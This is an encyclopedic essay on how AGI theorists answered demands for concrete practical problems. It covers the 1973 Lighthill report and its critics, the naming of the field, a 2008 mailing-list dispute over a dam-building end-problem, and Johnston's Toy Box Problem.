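# Asking AGI theorists for concrete practical problems, and what the answers did for the field's credibility

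## What theoretical AGI research is and what its critics ask for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to handle a very wide range of problems, including ones that nobody built it for. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be. Theoretical AGI research proposes a general account of intelligence, as mathematics or as a design, before any working system shows the account's worth. Between 1973 and 2026, a state funder, fellow enthusiasts, donors and other scientists all asked AGI theorists, in some form, which practical problem their theories would solve, though they did not all mean the same thing by the question.

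### From general aims to specific problems

AI research aimed at general intelligence from the start. In the summer of 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon applied for a grant for ten men to study "artificial intelligence" for two months at Dartmouth College. Their application is the earliest known use of the term, according to *The history of "artificial intelligence"*. It rested on the conjecture that one could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind (quoted in Roitblat, 2025, *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*).

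The programs of those years fell well short. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver searched for solutions using rules of thumb to choose the next step. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving disks between pegs) and sums in which letters stand for digits. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel (2007) do not call these general problems, because solving them involves no learning.

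Researchers then narrowed their targets. Roitblat says they turned to specific problems at the end of the 1960s, and later to ones with economic value, such as finding cancer in radiological images. Wang, in his online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, updated since), dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it partly to the difficulty of the original problem. The Lighthill report, a review of AI for a British state funder, appeared during this period, in 1973.

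The problems on which AI succeeded, such as chess, suit a computer because they have a definite starting point, list of permitted moves and test for success. Roitblat recalls that as late as 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that winning at chess would take general intelligence, yet the programs that won did so by searching a tree of moves and countermoves. This is an awkward precedent for anyone who picks a task believing that only a general mind could do it. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson write in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* that once a machine has mastered a task, people tend to "demote" it and decide that it never required intelligence.

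AI researchers have disagreed about whether the field's narrowing was good. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the field's standard textbook, welcomed a discipline that rests its claims on theorems and experiments and shows "relevance to real-world applications rather than toy examples". Wang and Goertzel (2012) quote that passage to disagree with it in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on AGI theory. In their view, the many results in narrow domains had brought no clear progress toward general-purpose systems, and the field had split into parts that were hard to put back together.

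The two judgements are compatible. Russell and Norvig were describing the quality of evidence in the field's papers, while Wang and Goertzel were measuring the field against its founding aim. Researchers can get better at establishing narrow claims without getting any closer to that aim. Wang and Goertzel also gave their verdict in 2012, the year when, by Wang's own account, the impressive run of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) began.

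### How the field got its name

By the late 1990s, some computer scientists were frustrated that AI research had narrowed. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says the term "artificial general intelligence" became popular as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else.

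The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is a little older than the movement. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term, learned of that paper only years later. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He knew that title was "too controversial", so he emailed friends for a better one and settled on a suggestion from Shane Legg, who had once worked for him. According to *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), Peter Voss, another AGI developer, remembers choosing the term together with Goertzel and Legg. The two accounts agree on the period and on Legg's part, and their differences are minor.

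Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*, dated 2007, came out in November 2006. About 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006, a series of conferences began in 2008, and a journal followed in 2009. Wang writes that many of the people involved saw AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had taken over the name.

### Three kinds of theory

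Wang divides an AGI project into a theory in ordinary language, a model that states the theory in symbols, and a program that runs the model. Critics who ask for practical results are asking about the program. Some kinds of theory are much further than others from being implemented as a program.

A formal model of an ideal agent defines the best possible behaviour, regardless of how much computation it would take. In chess, for example, a perfect player examines every line of play to the end of the game and picks the move that guarantees the best result against the best replies. This is easy to define, but no existing computer could finish the calculation for an opening move. Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends this sort of definition from one game to any computable environment. AIXI is defined exactly but is incomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it in general. People can instead build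 approximations, which are systems that can run because they replace the incomputable or infeasible parts of an ideal with parts that need less computation.

Cognitive architectures are designs for a whole mind, including memory, reasoning, perception and action. ACT-R, a long-running project to model human thought, holds part of its knowledge as rules of the form "in this situation, do that". When several rules apply, an equation estimates the net benefit of each, and the program uses the rule with the highest value. Other equations use the history of a fact's use to determine whether the program retrieves it from memory, and how fast. Researchers build ACT-R models of particular tasks, such as the Towers of Hanoi and the control of aircraft, and compare the results with those of people doing the same tasks. They can therefore test an architecture of this sort long before it amounts to a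 general mind, although the comparison measures its likeness to people more than its usefulness.

Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should work, aimed at making future AI safe. Suppose a program is designing a successor that will reason better than it does, and it cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do. What would the program have to establish before it could rightly hand over control? An answer would be a definition or a theorem rather than a product.

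Wang and Goertzel defend theory partly on practical grounds. They argue that a good theory lets engineers set objectives, justify assumptions, lay out milestones and compare systems, and that a mistake in the theory will eventually cause problems in the project that technical fixes can rarely solve. This seems right as far as it goes, but it also invites critics to ask what milestones a theory provides.

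### Programs as hypotheses

Several of these theories represent a hypothesis about some data as a computer program that prints the data, and use the program's length to measure how simple the hypothesis is.

A program of a few dozen characters, "write 01 five hundred times", can produce a thousand-digit string that alternates between 0 and 1. If the thousand digits instead record coin tosses, a program that produces them almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole string.

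Suppose someone has seen only the first hundred digits of the alternating string. The hypotheses "alternate forever" and "alternate for a hundred digits, then write only 1s" fit those digits equally well. The program for the second is longer because it has to include an extra instruction and the point at which to switch. A reasoner who prefers shorter programs will therefore consider continued alternation more likely. This is Occam's razor, the advice to favour the simpler explanation, with simplicity measured by program length.

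Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, built a general method of prediction based on program length. It takes every program that reproduces the observations so far and predicts what comes next from their outputs, giving shorter programs more weight. Program length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes this measure by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to the other. A more serious obstacle is that nobody can carry out the method exactly, because some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance.

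### Three requests that people confuse

A critic who asks for a practical problem may want the theorist to name a useful application, meaning a concrete problem that somebody would pay to have solved. A problem is concrete if it is stated precisely enough that an outsider could tell whether a system had solved it. The theorist can meet this request in one sentence.

Other critics want a demonstration, in which they watch a working system do a chosen task, without a standard comparison to other systems. The task can be a toy problem, a small, simplified problem that researchers use to study a method and that has no practical use itself.

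A critic can also ask the theorist to accept a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare systems. Accepting it means agreeing beforehand that the score will count.

Proposals do not always fit under one heading. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of future AI, has discussed two of them. The "coffee test" of Goertzel and colleagues, which requires a machine to go into an average American house and make coffee, is a demonstration. The Loebner Prize, as MIRI describes it, offered $100,000 for a program that could fool half the judges into thinking it human over thirty minutes, and smaller sums for the best entrant each year. The yearly comparison resembles a benchmark, although free conversation is not really a fixed set of tasks.

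A hypothetical theory shows how much the requests can differ. Suppose a researcher holds that intelligence is the reuse of old plans, so that a mind in a new situation finds the most similar past one and adapts the plan that worked then. When asked for an application, she names railway breakdowns. When a train fails, a dispatcher has to get the other trains moving within the hour, and a system with a memory of earlier breakdowns could adapt the earlier solutions. The task is useful, and any passenger could check the result. Her answer meets the request for an application even though she has not built anything.

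A year later she has a program that steers four simulated trains around a blocked track, a demonstration that no railway would buy. A critic proposes a benchmark of five hundred recorded breakdowns, scored by total minutes of delay. If she accepts, her program may well lose to ordinary scheduling software that works only for railways. She can answer that she never claimed to have the best railway scheduler, only a mechanism that would work equally well for cooking or chess, and that a test on one subject can't settle that claim. She would be correct, but she could give the same answer if the theory were worthless.

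The real field has the same difficulty. In 2007 Wang and Goertzel used "AGI" to mean a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". No single failure refutes a claim about potential, since the system may have lacked the proper experience. A success is also hard to interpret because, as Roitblat points out, a system can pass a test by a general method or by one that works only for that test, and the pass alone doesn't show which it used.

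### The field's standing in the 2000s

In this report, credibility means the willingness of funders, other researchers and the public to take a field's claims seriously and to support it. Credibility is different from truth, since people can doubt a correct theory for decades or put a great deal of money into a mistaken one.

AGI research had little credibility among AI researchers in the 2000s, and its advocates admitted as much. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in their preface that the work they collected had kept "a very low profile" in the scientific community and had lacked even a name. They opened the book with a remark made in 2000 by Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal: "Only a small community has concentrated on general intelligence." Wang complained in 2006 that mainstream AI worked on domain-specific problems and was "not what it should be". The preface to Goertzel and Wang's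 *Advances in artificial general intelligence* (2007), which collects the papers from the 2006 workshop, describes the topic as "far from a frivolous one". In the same volume, Wang and Goertzel answered common objections, including that AGI was impossible, that it was too early to work on it, that the research was not fruitful, and that AGI was "nothing but hype".

All of these sources except Minsky belonged to the movement, and founders of a new field have some reason to present themselves as neglected. The list of objections is probably the best evidence that they were, because people who want support do not usually invent accusations of hype against themselves. The neglect was not total, though. Goertzel (2007) mentioned that mainstream AI conferences had begun to hold workshops on human-level intelligence, in the same talk in which he deplored how "distressingly little research" there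 was on systems that reflect on themselves and learn creatively.

A critic could distrust the field and still take its ambition seriously. Yann LeCun, a leading figure in deep learning, later spoke of a "thin domain of research" that aims at human-level intelligence and is still "sufficiently grounded in science and engineering methodologies to bring real progress in technology", as quoted in McKinsey's *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence*. A theorist who named a concrete problem and then solved it could have claimed a place in that domain.

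## The Lighthill report of 1973 and the demand for applications

Three decades before the AGI movement had a name, British AI researchers had to defend work that had no obvious use. The Science Research Council, the main public funder of science in British universities, was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an independent survey. Lighthill, who had no background in AI, spent about two months on it and finished in July 1972. The Council published the survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

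There was also a dispute at the University of Edinburgh, home of one of the country's two main AI groups. The university was pressing for an American computer, the DEC System 10, and its AI researchers were at odds with one another. *What is science for?* (Jon Agar, 2020) shows that the Council gave this apparently independent survey a preliminary steer. *Brain boxes* (Royal Society, 2025) describes the steer as quite strong and mentions the Council's worries about cost. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), writing that the commission's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

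If so, the Council chose its reviewer well. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill delayed his 1952 paper, which founded the study of aerodynamic noise, by sixteen months to rewrite it so that aircraft engine designers could understand it. He would probably have distrusted research without a user no matter who had asked for his opinion. His argument therefore needs an answer, even if the Council had its own reasons for wanting it.

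### Two purposes and a bridge

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term aims. Category A, "Advanced Automation", aimed to replace people in particular jobs, such as reading handwriting, translating, assembling products and packing containers. Category C used computer models to study the central nervous system, including the psychology of vision, memory and language. The B in Category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". By a robot he meant any device or program that mimics some human functions without trying to replace people in a useful activity. This included chess programs and programs that moved imaginary blocks around a table top.

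People outside AI could judge work in categories A and C. An engineer could compare a category A system with whatever industry already used. Lighthill's example was an automatic landing system for aircraft that relied on conventional control engineering. The Air Registration Board had accepted that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. A psychologist or neurobiologist could compare a category C model with experimental data. But category B included programs that stacked simulated blocks, which nobody outside AI needed, so Lighthill asked what the category contributed to the other two and found too little to justify treating AI as a single field.

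Category A also had its disappointments, most notoriously machine translation, and here Lighthill had a precedent. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific committee sponsored by the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, had issued a damning report on machine translation, after which, as Haigh recounts, American funding for it dried up. ALPAC had an easier job than Lighthill, because a translation program has a definite product that a reader who knows both languages can judge. Lighthill was extending the same kind of judgement to research that had no particular product.

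Lighthill's argument also rested partly on his classification where it should have rested on evidence. He defined category B as research that neither does a useful job nor models the nervous system, and then complained that its purpose was hard to find. Any robot that became useful would move to category A and stop counting in B's favour. Michie noticed this at the time, pointing out that Lighthill's scheme put a chess program in B and a parcel-packing robot in A. Agar finds it ironic that Michie himself, in a 1964 study for the Council, had drawn computing research as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, the nervous system at the other and a bridge between them marked with a question mark.

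### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill also argued, independently of his categories, that programs had succeeded only when their authors built in a great deal of knowledge about one subject. One of his examples was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. He blamed the failure of general methods in particular on the combinatorial explosion, the extremely fast growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a solution takes r steps and a program has n choices at each one, there are n<sup>r</sup> paths to consider.

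Suppose a puzzle allows three moves at each step and a computer can check a million sequences of moves per second. The computer can check all 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 sequences of ten moves in about 0.06 seconds. Twenty moves give about 3.5 billion sequences, which take nearly an hour. Thirty moves give about 206 trillion, which take six and a half years. A computer a thousand times faster would get only about six moves further in the same time. This is why Lighthill thought better hardware would not make the general methods practical.

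A heuristic, or rule of thumb, can shrink the search. If a rule lets the program ignore one of the three moves at every step, thirty moves leave 2<sup>30</sup> sequences, or about 1.07 billion, and the search takes eighteen minutes. But the rule may throw away the right move. Lighthill complained that people had supplied the rules. In chess, they had written the formula that scored each position, and the machine contributed speed and reliability. Even so, the best programs played only at the level of an English county club player.

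Lighthill took one piece of category B work very seriously. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, had written SHRDLU, a program that conversed in English about a simulated table top, stacked blocks on command and queried ambiguous or impossible orders. Lighthill called the thesis exceptional but thought its main value was to the psychology of language. A large computer could barely keep up a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat the same methods in a much wider world.

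Lighthill's critics were unimpressed by his argument about the combinatorial explosion. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the problem for years and that finding good heuristics was one purpose of category B. He called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could ever cope with large bodies of knowledge "almost an act of faith". John McCarthy, in his 1974 *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, agreed that the problem was old but admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics. Neither critic had a general method for overcoming it, and Sutherland conceded that there was no solution in sight to the problem of getting a program to create its own heuristics.

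### Replies that rejected the criterion

Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic". He argued that basic AI should aim to discover which mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and what principles they share, whether or not those mechanisms were cheap or used by any animal. Researchers should therefore choose problems for what they can learn from them, and a practical problem may be a bad choice. For example, the economical way to land an aircraft is to guide it down a radio beam, which requires no intelligence and so reveals nothing about it. Robots had been instructive because they had to deal with the real world. Researchers realised how messy raw camera images were only when they gave them to machines. Some edges of an object produce no visible line, and some lines correspond to no edge.

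McCarthy likewise held that AI had a subject of its own, the structure of information and of problem solving, which people could study without reference to applications or brains. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. He also showed how experiment could advance this study. Experience with chess programs had shown that choosing which moves to examine mattered even more than the formula for scoring positions, because programs usually went wrong by overlooking a line of play. Lighthill, like the first chess programmers, had assumed that a program's skill lay in the formula. This was a real finding, even though chess programs had no market.

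McCarthy complained that AI suffered from a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works. Such a demonstration would satisfy many critics who ask for results, but McCarthy thought it contributed little to the science. He was also tired of general schemes of intelligence whose inventors wrongly predicted what computers would achieve by certain dates. He expected one such scheme to prove adequate eventually, but he wanted the inventors to be more guarded in the meantime.

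The other two commentators were closer to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with him. Sutherland had defended basic AI partly by its by-products, especially programming languages, and Needham answered that many of the ideas were older than Sutherland supposed or came from elsewhere. He had met one "recent insight" sixteen years earlier, in work on language and computers: that a program cannot finish with grammar before starting on meaning. Needham himself used the by-products argument to defend machine translation. It was a technological failure, he wrote, but its researchers had learned a good deal about language and about searching large collections of data. He accepted that heuristic search had some general principles, and cited one theorem, but doubted that there were many more to find.

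Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who led a theoretical psychology unit at Edinburgh, welcomed Lighthill's questions as his most valuable contribution. Longuet-Higgins would ask of a technological project what it was meant to achieve, what it would cost and how likely it was to succeed, and of a scientific project which science it would enrich. His own answer to the last question was psychology. A theory of thinking written as a program has to be complete enough to run, and running it reveals its defects. He suggested the name "cognitive science" for the studies that would benefit. Longuet-Higgins thus accepted that AI needed a purpose outside itself, but he was more optimistic than Lighthill that abstract theories of the mind could meet that requirement.

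### Replies that offered a practical task

Michie, the commentator with the most to lose, compared robots to wind tunnels. Engineers use a wind tunnel to test aerodynamics, the theory that covers both aircraft and birds, not as a bridge between the two. He saw robots as test equipment for a theory of intelligence that was still primitive. He also named automatic assembly, the analysis of mass spectra, the planning of chemical syntheses and the balancing of assembly lines as applications. He then asked the Council to leave the choice of problems to researchers and to judge them by what they did for computer programming, a test his group was well placed to pass.

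Michie was an odd target for a charge of uselessness. James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, says Michie directed large projects towards goals that could be linked with industrial applications. Michie also helped launch a company to sell software for POP-2, a programming language from his department. Agar wonders whether Lighthill knew of this or set it aside.

McCarthy took Lighthill's aircraft example and made it harder. Conventional engineering could land a plane because radio signals gave its exact position relative to a straight, clear runway. AI would be needed to land on an unprepared dirt strip that the system had to find by sight and that might have cows or potholes on it. It would also be needed to drive a car in an uncontrolled environment. Both problems were concrete, but McCarthy admitted that AI was not nearly ready to solve the second, so he could offer it only as a goal. He made a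 more testable claim about chess, betting £250 that programs would improve on the level of an experienced amateur by 1978. He lost the bet when David Levy, the chess master who had taken the other side, beat the best program that year.

Another suggestion came in a December 1973 letter from a correspondent named Rutovitz, who proposed the "crawler" that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was planning to send to Mars as a practical case of category B work. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a vehicle there has to cope with some obstacles by itself. The example is a good one, but Lighthill had already listed exploration of hostile environments under category A, so he could have accepted it without changing his opinion of B.

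On 9 May 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, in an event the BBC filmed for television. Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. A week later, eleven American researchers, including Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute, wrote to Flowers.

### Did the report end British AI?

According to the usual account, which appears in Russell and Norvig's textbook, the British government ended support for AI research at most universities on the basis of the report. The introduction to the online edition of the symposium similarly blames Lighthill for a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Many writers have since blamed the report for an international "AI winter" from 1974 to 1980.

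Haigh doubts that the report did serious damage outside Britain. In 1973 the US Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon agency that had paid for much of American AI, from funding research without a direct military use. That law explains any cuts at the big American laboratories more directly than a British survey does. Haigh also looked for signs that the field was shrinking and found none. The AI interest group of the US-based Association for Computing Machinery had 1,241 members when the report came out and about 3,500 by mid-1978. But membership measures interest, which can grow even while a field's best-known laboratories lose money. It is also weak evidence about Britain, where it is still plausible that Lighthill did serious damage.

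The effects at Edinburgh are disputed. Lighthill maintained in a 1982 letter, which Agar found in his papers, that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI there to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill had an interest in defending his report, but in the same year Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that they considered the department viable. Large-scale public money returned soon afterwards through the Alvey Programme, a national computing initiative, under the heading of "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". British AI had recovered its credibility with programs that rely on detailed knowledge of a subject, a kind that Lighthill approved of.

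### Freddy II and the later record

Michie complained that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robotics work. By 1973 the group there had a robot, Freddy II, that could build a toy car from a heap of parts. It separated the parts, recognised them with an overhead camera and fitted them together by touch. Lighthill had named factory assembly as one of the most promising areas of category A, and cited a £40 million Japanese programme to automate it. So within about a year of his survey, a laboratory he associated with category B had demonstrated a category A task, which is what bridging research should do. It was still a toy problem, and people had to show the robot each new set of parts and program each assembly, which fits Lighthill's observation that success came from knowledge people put in.

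Lighthill's forecasts covered twenty-five years, and he declined to speculate further. They held up fairly well. No general-purpose learning system of the kind he thought unrealistic appeared in that time. When Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov in 1997, it relied mainly on fast search and a scoring formula designed by people, much as he had described chess programs in 1972. He was wrong about handwriting recognition, which he thought "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks trained on examples to read the amounts on cheques. Translation programs good enough for everyday use came after the period he covered, and they too learned from large collections of text. Lighthill had thought that learning from examples was feasible only for tiny vocabularies, but it later did some of the category A jobs on his list.

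## A 2008 dispute on the AGI mailing list about example problems

In February 2008, Mike Tintner made a similar demand of the people who argued about AGI on a public mailing list, though unlike Lighthill, he couldn't cost a laboratory its grant. Benjamin Johnston, a doctoral student at the University of Technology, Sydney, answered him at length. Their messages can't show how common either view was among AGI researchers, because they come from only two people on a busy list.

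The list was part of Goertzel's efforts to build a community. In MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he recalls having to dig around to find enough researchers for his first book on the subject. The list existed by May 2003, when Yudkowsky (2003) was arguing there about the safety of future AI in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, although Goertzel dates it to 2004. Anyone could join, so researchers with systems to build debated with amateurs such as Tintner, who admitted to knowing next to nothing about programming.

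### Bricks, rocks and water

Tintner thought AGI researchers started from the kind of programming they enjoyed and never reached the problems that make intelligence general. He wanted them to apply each approach to an "end-problem", a task that requires a system to apply what it has learned in an unfamiliar domain. His example was a system that has learned to build with Lego bricks on solid ground and must then dam water with rocks. It would have to recognise irregular rocks as building blocks and cope with a foundation under water. He predicted that genetic algorithms would fail at this task, and he complained that people on the list "shunned" such problems "like the plague".

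A genetic algorithm improves a set of candidate solutions by a procedure modelled on evolution. It scores every candidate, discards the poor ones, and makes new candidates from the rest by combining parts of two (crossover) or altering one at random (mutation). It then repeats the process with the new set. Johnston pointed out that the same algorithm could teach a robot with legs to walk and a robot with fins to swim, if it rewarded movement in both cases.

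For the dam, Johnston imagined a robot that had evolved four rules for building brick walls: start with the base, put Lego blocks on other Lego blocks, keep the height even, and leave no gaps. A mutation then replaces "Lego block" with the broader category "thing", so the rules also apply to rocks. He suggested that a genetic algorithm designed for AGI might favour mutations that make a rule more general or more specific, because these are so useful in solving problems. The robot could evolve its ability to recognise building blocks in a similar way, starting from simple visual features. As a partial precedent, he described the software of a RoboCup (robot football) group that shared his laboratory. Their robot would chase a ball of a new colour or shape once somebody had edited the software's description of a ball.

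Tintner replied that people had done the generalising in these examples. The walking robot's "minders", rather than the robot, had noticed that its skill might be adapted to water. The RoboCup example has the same weakness, because a person rewrote the description of the ball.

Johnston's sketch explains how a rule about bricks could become a rule about rocks, but not how the system would discover that this was the right change. "Thing" also covers twigs, fish and the robot's own arm. "Heavy solid object" would be a better category, but a genetic algorithm will select it only if it scores higher, and the sketch leaves out where the scores come from. Building a trial dam for every combination of rule changes would soon run into Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. A genetic algorithm would try only a fraction of the combinations, but it needs partial successes to guide it, and many bad dams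 hold back no water at all.

The fourth rule is also a problem, because stacked rocks leave gaps however carefully the robot places them. It would have to think of filling the gaps with mud or gravel, which brick walls had not required. Broadening a word in an old rule does not produce that idea. Overall, Johnston restated the challenge in the language of genetic algorithms more than he answered it.

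He had offered the sketch only as a possibility, and he objected to Tintner dismissing ideas that nobody had properly tried. By that logic, he wrote, he must be a bad cook because the raw chicken in his fridge was inedible. The objection is fair, although an untried idea gives no grounds for confidence either. Tintner's own theory was no further along. Tintner held that the human mind has a "general activity language" and learns each skill as an example of some broader activity, and he promised to give the details another time. By his own standard, he should have explained to the list how a mind with such a language gets from bricks to rocks.

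### Whether the dam problem could be failed

Tintner never specified how wide the stream was, how long the dam had to hold, how many attempts the robot had or how much help it could get. He could easily have done so. For example, a robot trained only on bricks might get one day to build a dam that holds back half a metre of water for an hour, and anyone could check the result.

Tintner was asking for an explanation of how an approach might build the dam, and only he could decide whether an explanation was good enough. After Johnston gave one, Tintner asked for an explicit "real world generalization procedure" that would cover any change of domain, which looks like a new and harder demand. In his defence, he had asked from the beginning how the system would recognise rocks as building blocks, and Johnston had said little more than that it could evolve the ability.

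Specifying an AGI problem fully may also be a mistake. A former developer on OpenCog, Goertzel's AGI project, wrote in 2010 that what distinguishes AGI is the ability to solve problems that are "not necessarily formally specified". If so, a researcher who turns the dam into a formal problem has already done part of the machine's work. However, the judge can use an exact criterion even if the machine's instructions are vague. For example, the judge can measure the water when the robot has been told only to keep the field from flooding.

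### Johnston's defence of the researchers

Johnston denied that researchers avoided end-problems. He wrote that they all had long-term challenge problems but lacked the time, resources, knowledge and algorithms to be very ambitious. Academics especially needed such problems because, without an agreed measure of intelligence, they had few other ways to evaluate their claims.

His own record supports him. He said he was starting small, with a public collection of commonsense reasoning problems, the Commonsense Reasoning *Problem Page*. In one of them, a cook cracks an egg on the edge of a glass bowl and empties it into the bowl. A solution has to represent the knowledge needed to work out what will happen, and it should also handle variants, such as a bowl made of loose-leaf paper, an upside-down bowl, or a coconut instead of an egg. According to the page, anyone who meets no difficulty should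 be suspicious of the solution. A year before the dispute, Johnston and Williams (2007) had tackled the egg problem with a rough physical simulation in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*.

Another developer, Stephen Reed, was equally specific that month. His *Roadmap for the Texai project* (2008) described a planned dialogue system that would start with a small vocabulary and learn the rest of its words through conversation. These two projects refute the claim that AGI developers always avoided naming a challenge problem, though they don't show that every developer had one. But neither project required a system to transfer a skill from one domain to another, which was what Tintner cared about.

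Johnston then explained why people said so little about their problems on the list. A researcher who announces a problem far beyond current methods risks looking like a "kook". One who describes a toy problem seems to be thinking too small, even with a good argument that it is a necessary first step. A medium-sized problem will have holes, and critics will attack it for not being general enough. He thought theses, books and journal articles suited such problems better because they leave room to explain the limitations.

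The list's discussions partly support this. In *The crux of the problem*, Mahoney (2006) wrote that early success with toy systems always misled researchers about how large a model of language must be. That is a reasonable objection, and it shows why a toy problem alone would not have satisfied everyone. But the trap mainly concerns a researcher's reputation. It explains why someone might keep quiet, and gives no reason to believe that person's theory. The commonsense collection also shows that researchers could discuss medium-sized problems productively when they had agreed beforehand what a solution should do.

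Johnston also argued that a researcher might do better to start with a general vision and choose a specific end-problem only after building the system. Teachers rarely hand out an exam in advance, he wrote, because students would memorise the answers. Similarly, a developer who knows the test can build something that passes it and does nothing else. Tintner had once proposed a simple mathematical test of creativity, and Johnston thought a randomised L-system could pass it. An L-system is a short set of rules for repeatedly replacing symbols, and a program can turn the resulting symbols into branching, plant-like drawings. Johnston expected people who had never seen an L-system to take the drawings for highly original work.

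The danger is real, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. But the comparison with exams supports less secrecy than Johnston wanted. Teachers keep the questions secret but publish the syllabus, so everyone knows what kinds of things students should be able to do. Students also don't set their own exams, whereas a researcher who picks the problem after finishing the system can pick one that the system happens to solve. It would be better for someone else to write the questions and keep them hidden, and Tintner came close to suggesting this when he told researchers to "invite additional tests".

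### Tintner's later complaint

In the summer of 2008 Tintner complained that he wanted to start from the problems an AGI must solve, and that nobody was interested in discussing them. He thought that AI and AGI programs alike worked by testing a set of options, and by then he was asking more specifically who defined the set. For example, Goertzel's agents in a virtual world had learned to go to a ball and pick it up, but either the agents or the programmer could have worked out which movements to try. An outsider could check this in any demonstration, and the answer would indicate how much of the generality came from the machine.

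The complaint was exaggerated. Johnston had discussed the dam with him in detail, and in October Goertzel answered a similar challenge about creative problems by referring him to a chapter of a 1997 book, which Goertzel admitted was "very high level". Goertzel added that nobody could explain an AGI's creative process in detail for a specific case, since nobody could do so for a human either. This is a good answer to a request for an explanation but not to a request for a demonstration, because people can see that a composer has written a song without knowing how she came up with the tune. By December the list had a thread about a framework for evaluating early AGI systems, and Tintner took part in an offshoot of it, *Human-centric AGI approach-paper* (2008).

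### The Toy Box Problem

Two years after the dispute, Johnston (2010) published an end-problem of his own in *The Toy Box Problem (and a Preliminary Solution)*. He does not mention Tintner, but he concedes something close to Tintner's point, that the existing commonsense problems offered little scope for testing whether a system could learn by itself.

In the new problem, a robot receives a box of unfamiliar toys and has time to play with them. It must then predict how they will behave, predict the behaviour of new toys that resemble them, and put the toys back in the box without damaging anything. The problem has sixteen versions, which combine four environments, from a simulated flat world to the real one, with four grades of toy, from simple objects to electronic devices. Johnston thought that a short project based on existing AGI proposals could solve the easiest version. The hardest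 was far beyond any technology of the time, and a robot that solved it could clean houses or make its way through rubble. The grading is a sensible answer to the difficulty he had created for himself, because it shows how work on the small problem could lead to the large one.

He still worried about people building systems to fit the test, so he left the problem without a formal definition or a strict measure. This makes the problem harder to game, though also harder for a system to fail. It gives researchers a shared scenario for discussing progress, but it is looser than the benchmarks other AGI researchers were trying to agree on.

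Johnston's preliminary solution dealt with part of the easiest version. The program received only images of a simulated flat world of boxes, balls, bagels and bananas. It estimated a toy's mass and springiness, simulated what would happen, and adjusted its estimates to match the images. After a single pair of observations, it predicted the toy's behaviour with 95 per cent pixel accuracy. Johnston called this learning rate astounding, but the measure is generous if most of the picture is background. If a toy covers 2 per cent of the picture, a program that wrongly predicts it will stay put will get about 96 per cent of the pixels right. Johnston gives no such baseline. The program also did not tidy up the toys, because he had not yet implemented the part that chooses actions.

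In this case, the answer to Tintner's question about options is that Johnston supplied the laws of physics and chose which two quantities the program would learn. In his dissertation, completed that October, Johnston (2010) reports that the full system could learn independently on standard commonsense problems, though he evaluated the system himself.

### Two reactions on a web forum

Goertzel's patience with all comers kept discussion on the list open, but it could also damage his own standing. One reader wrote on a web forum that he had found it arrogant to claim that most people who wanted to build AGI were utterly unsuited to it, until he read the AGI list. He was horrified by a message proposing that many neurons die at around the age of twelve, perhaps because of "insufficiently precise dimensional tagging", and that a newborn needs only to learn physics to become an AGI. He was most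 alarmed that Goertzel, whom he had admired six months earlier, repeatedly replied to such messages. He was only one reader, however, and had picked out one of the worst passages he could find.

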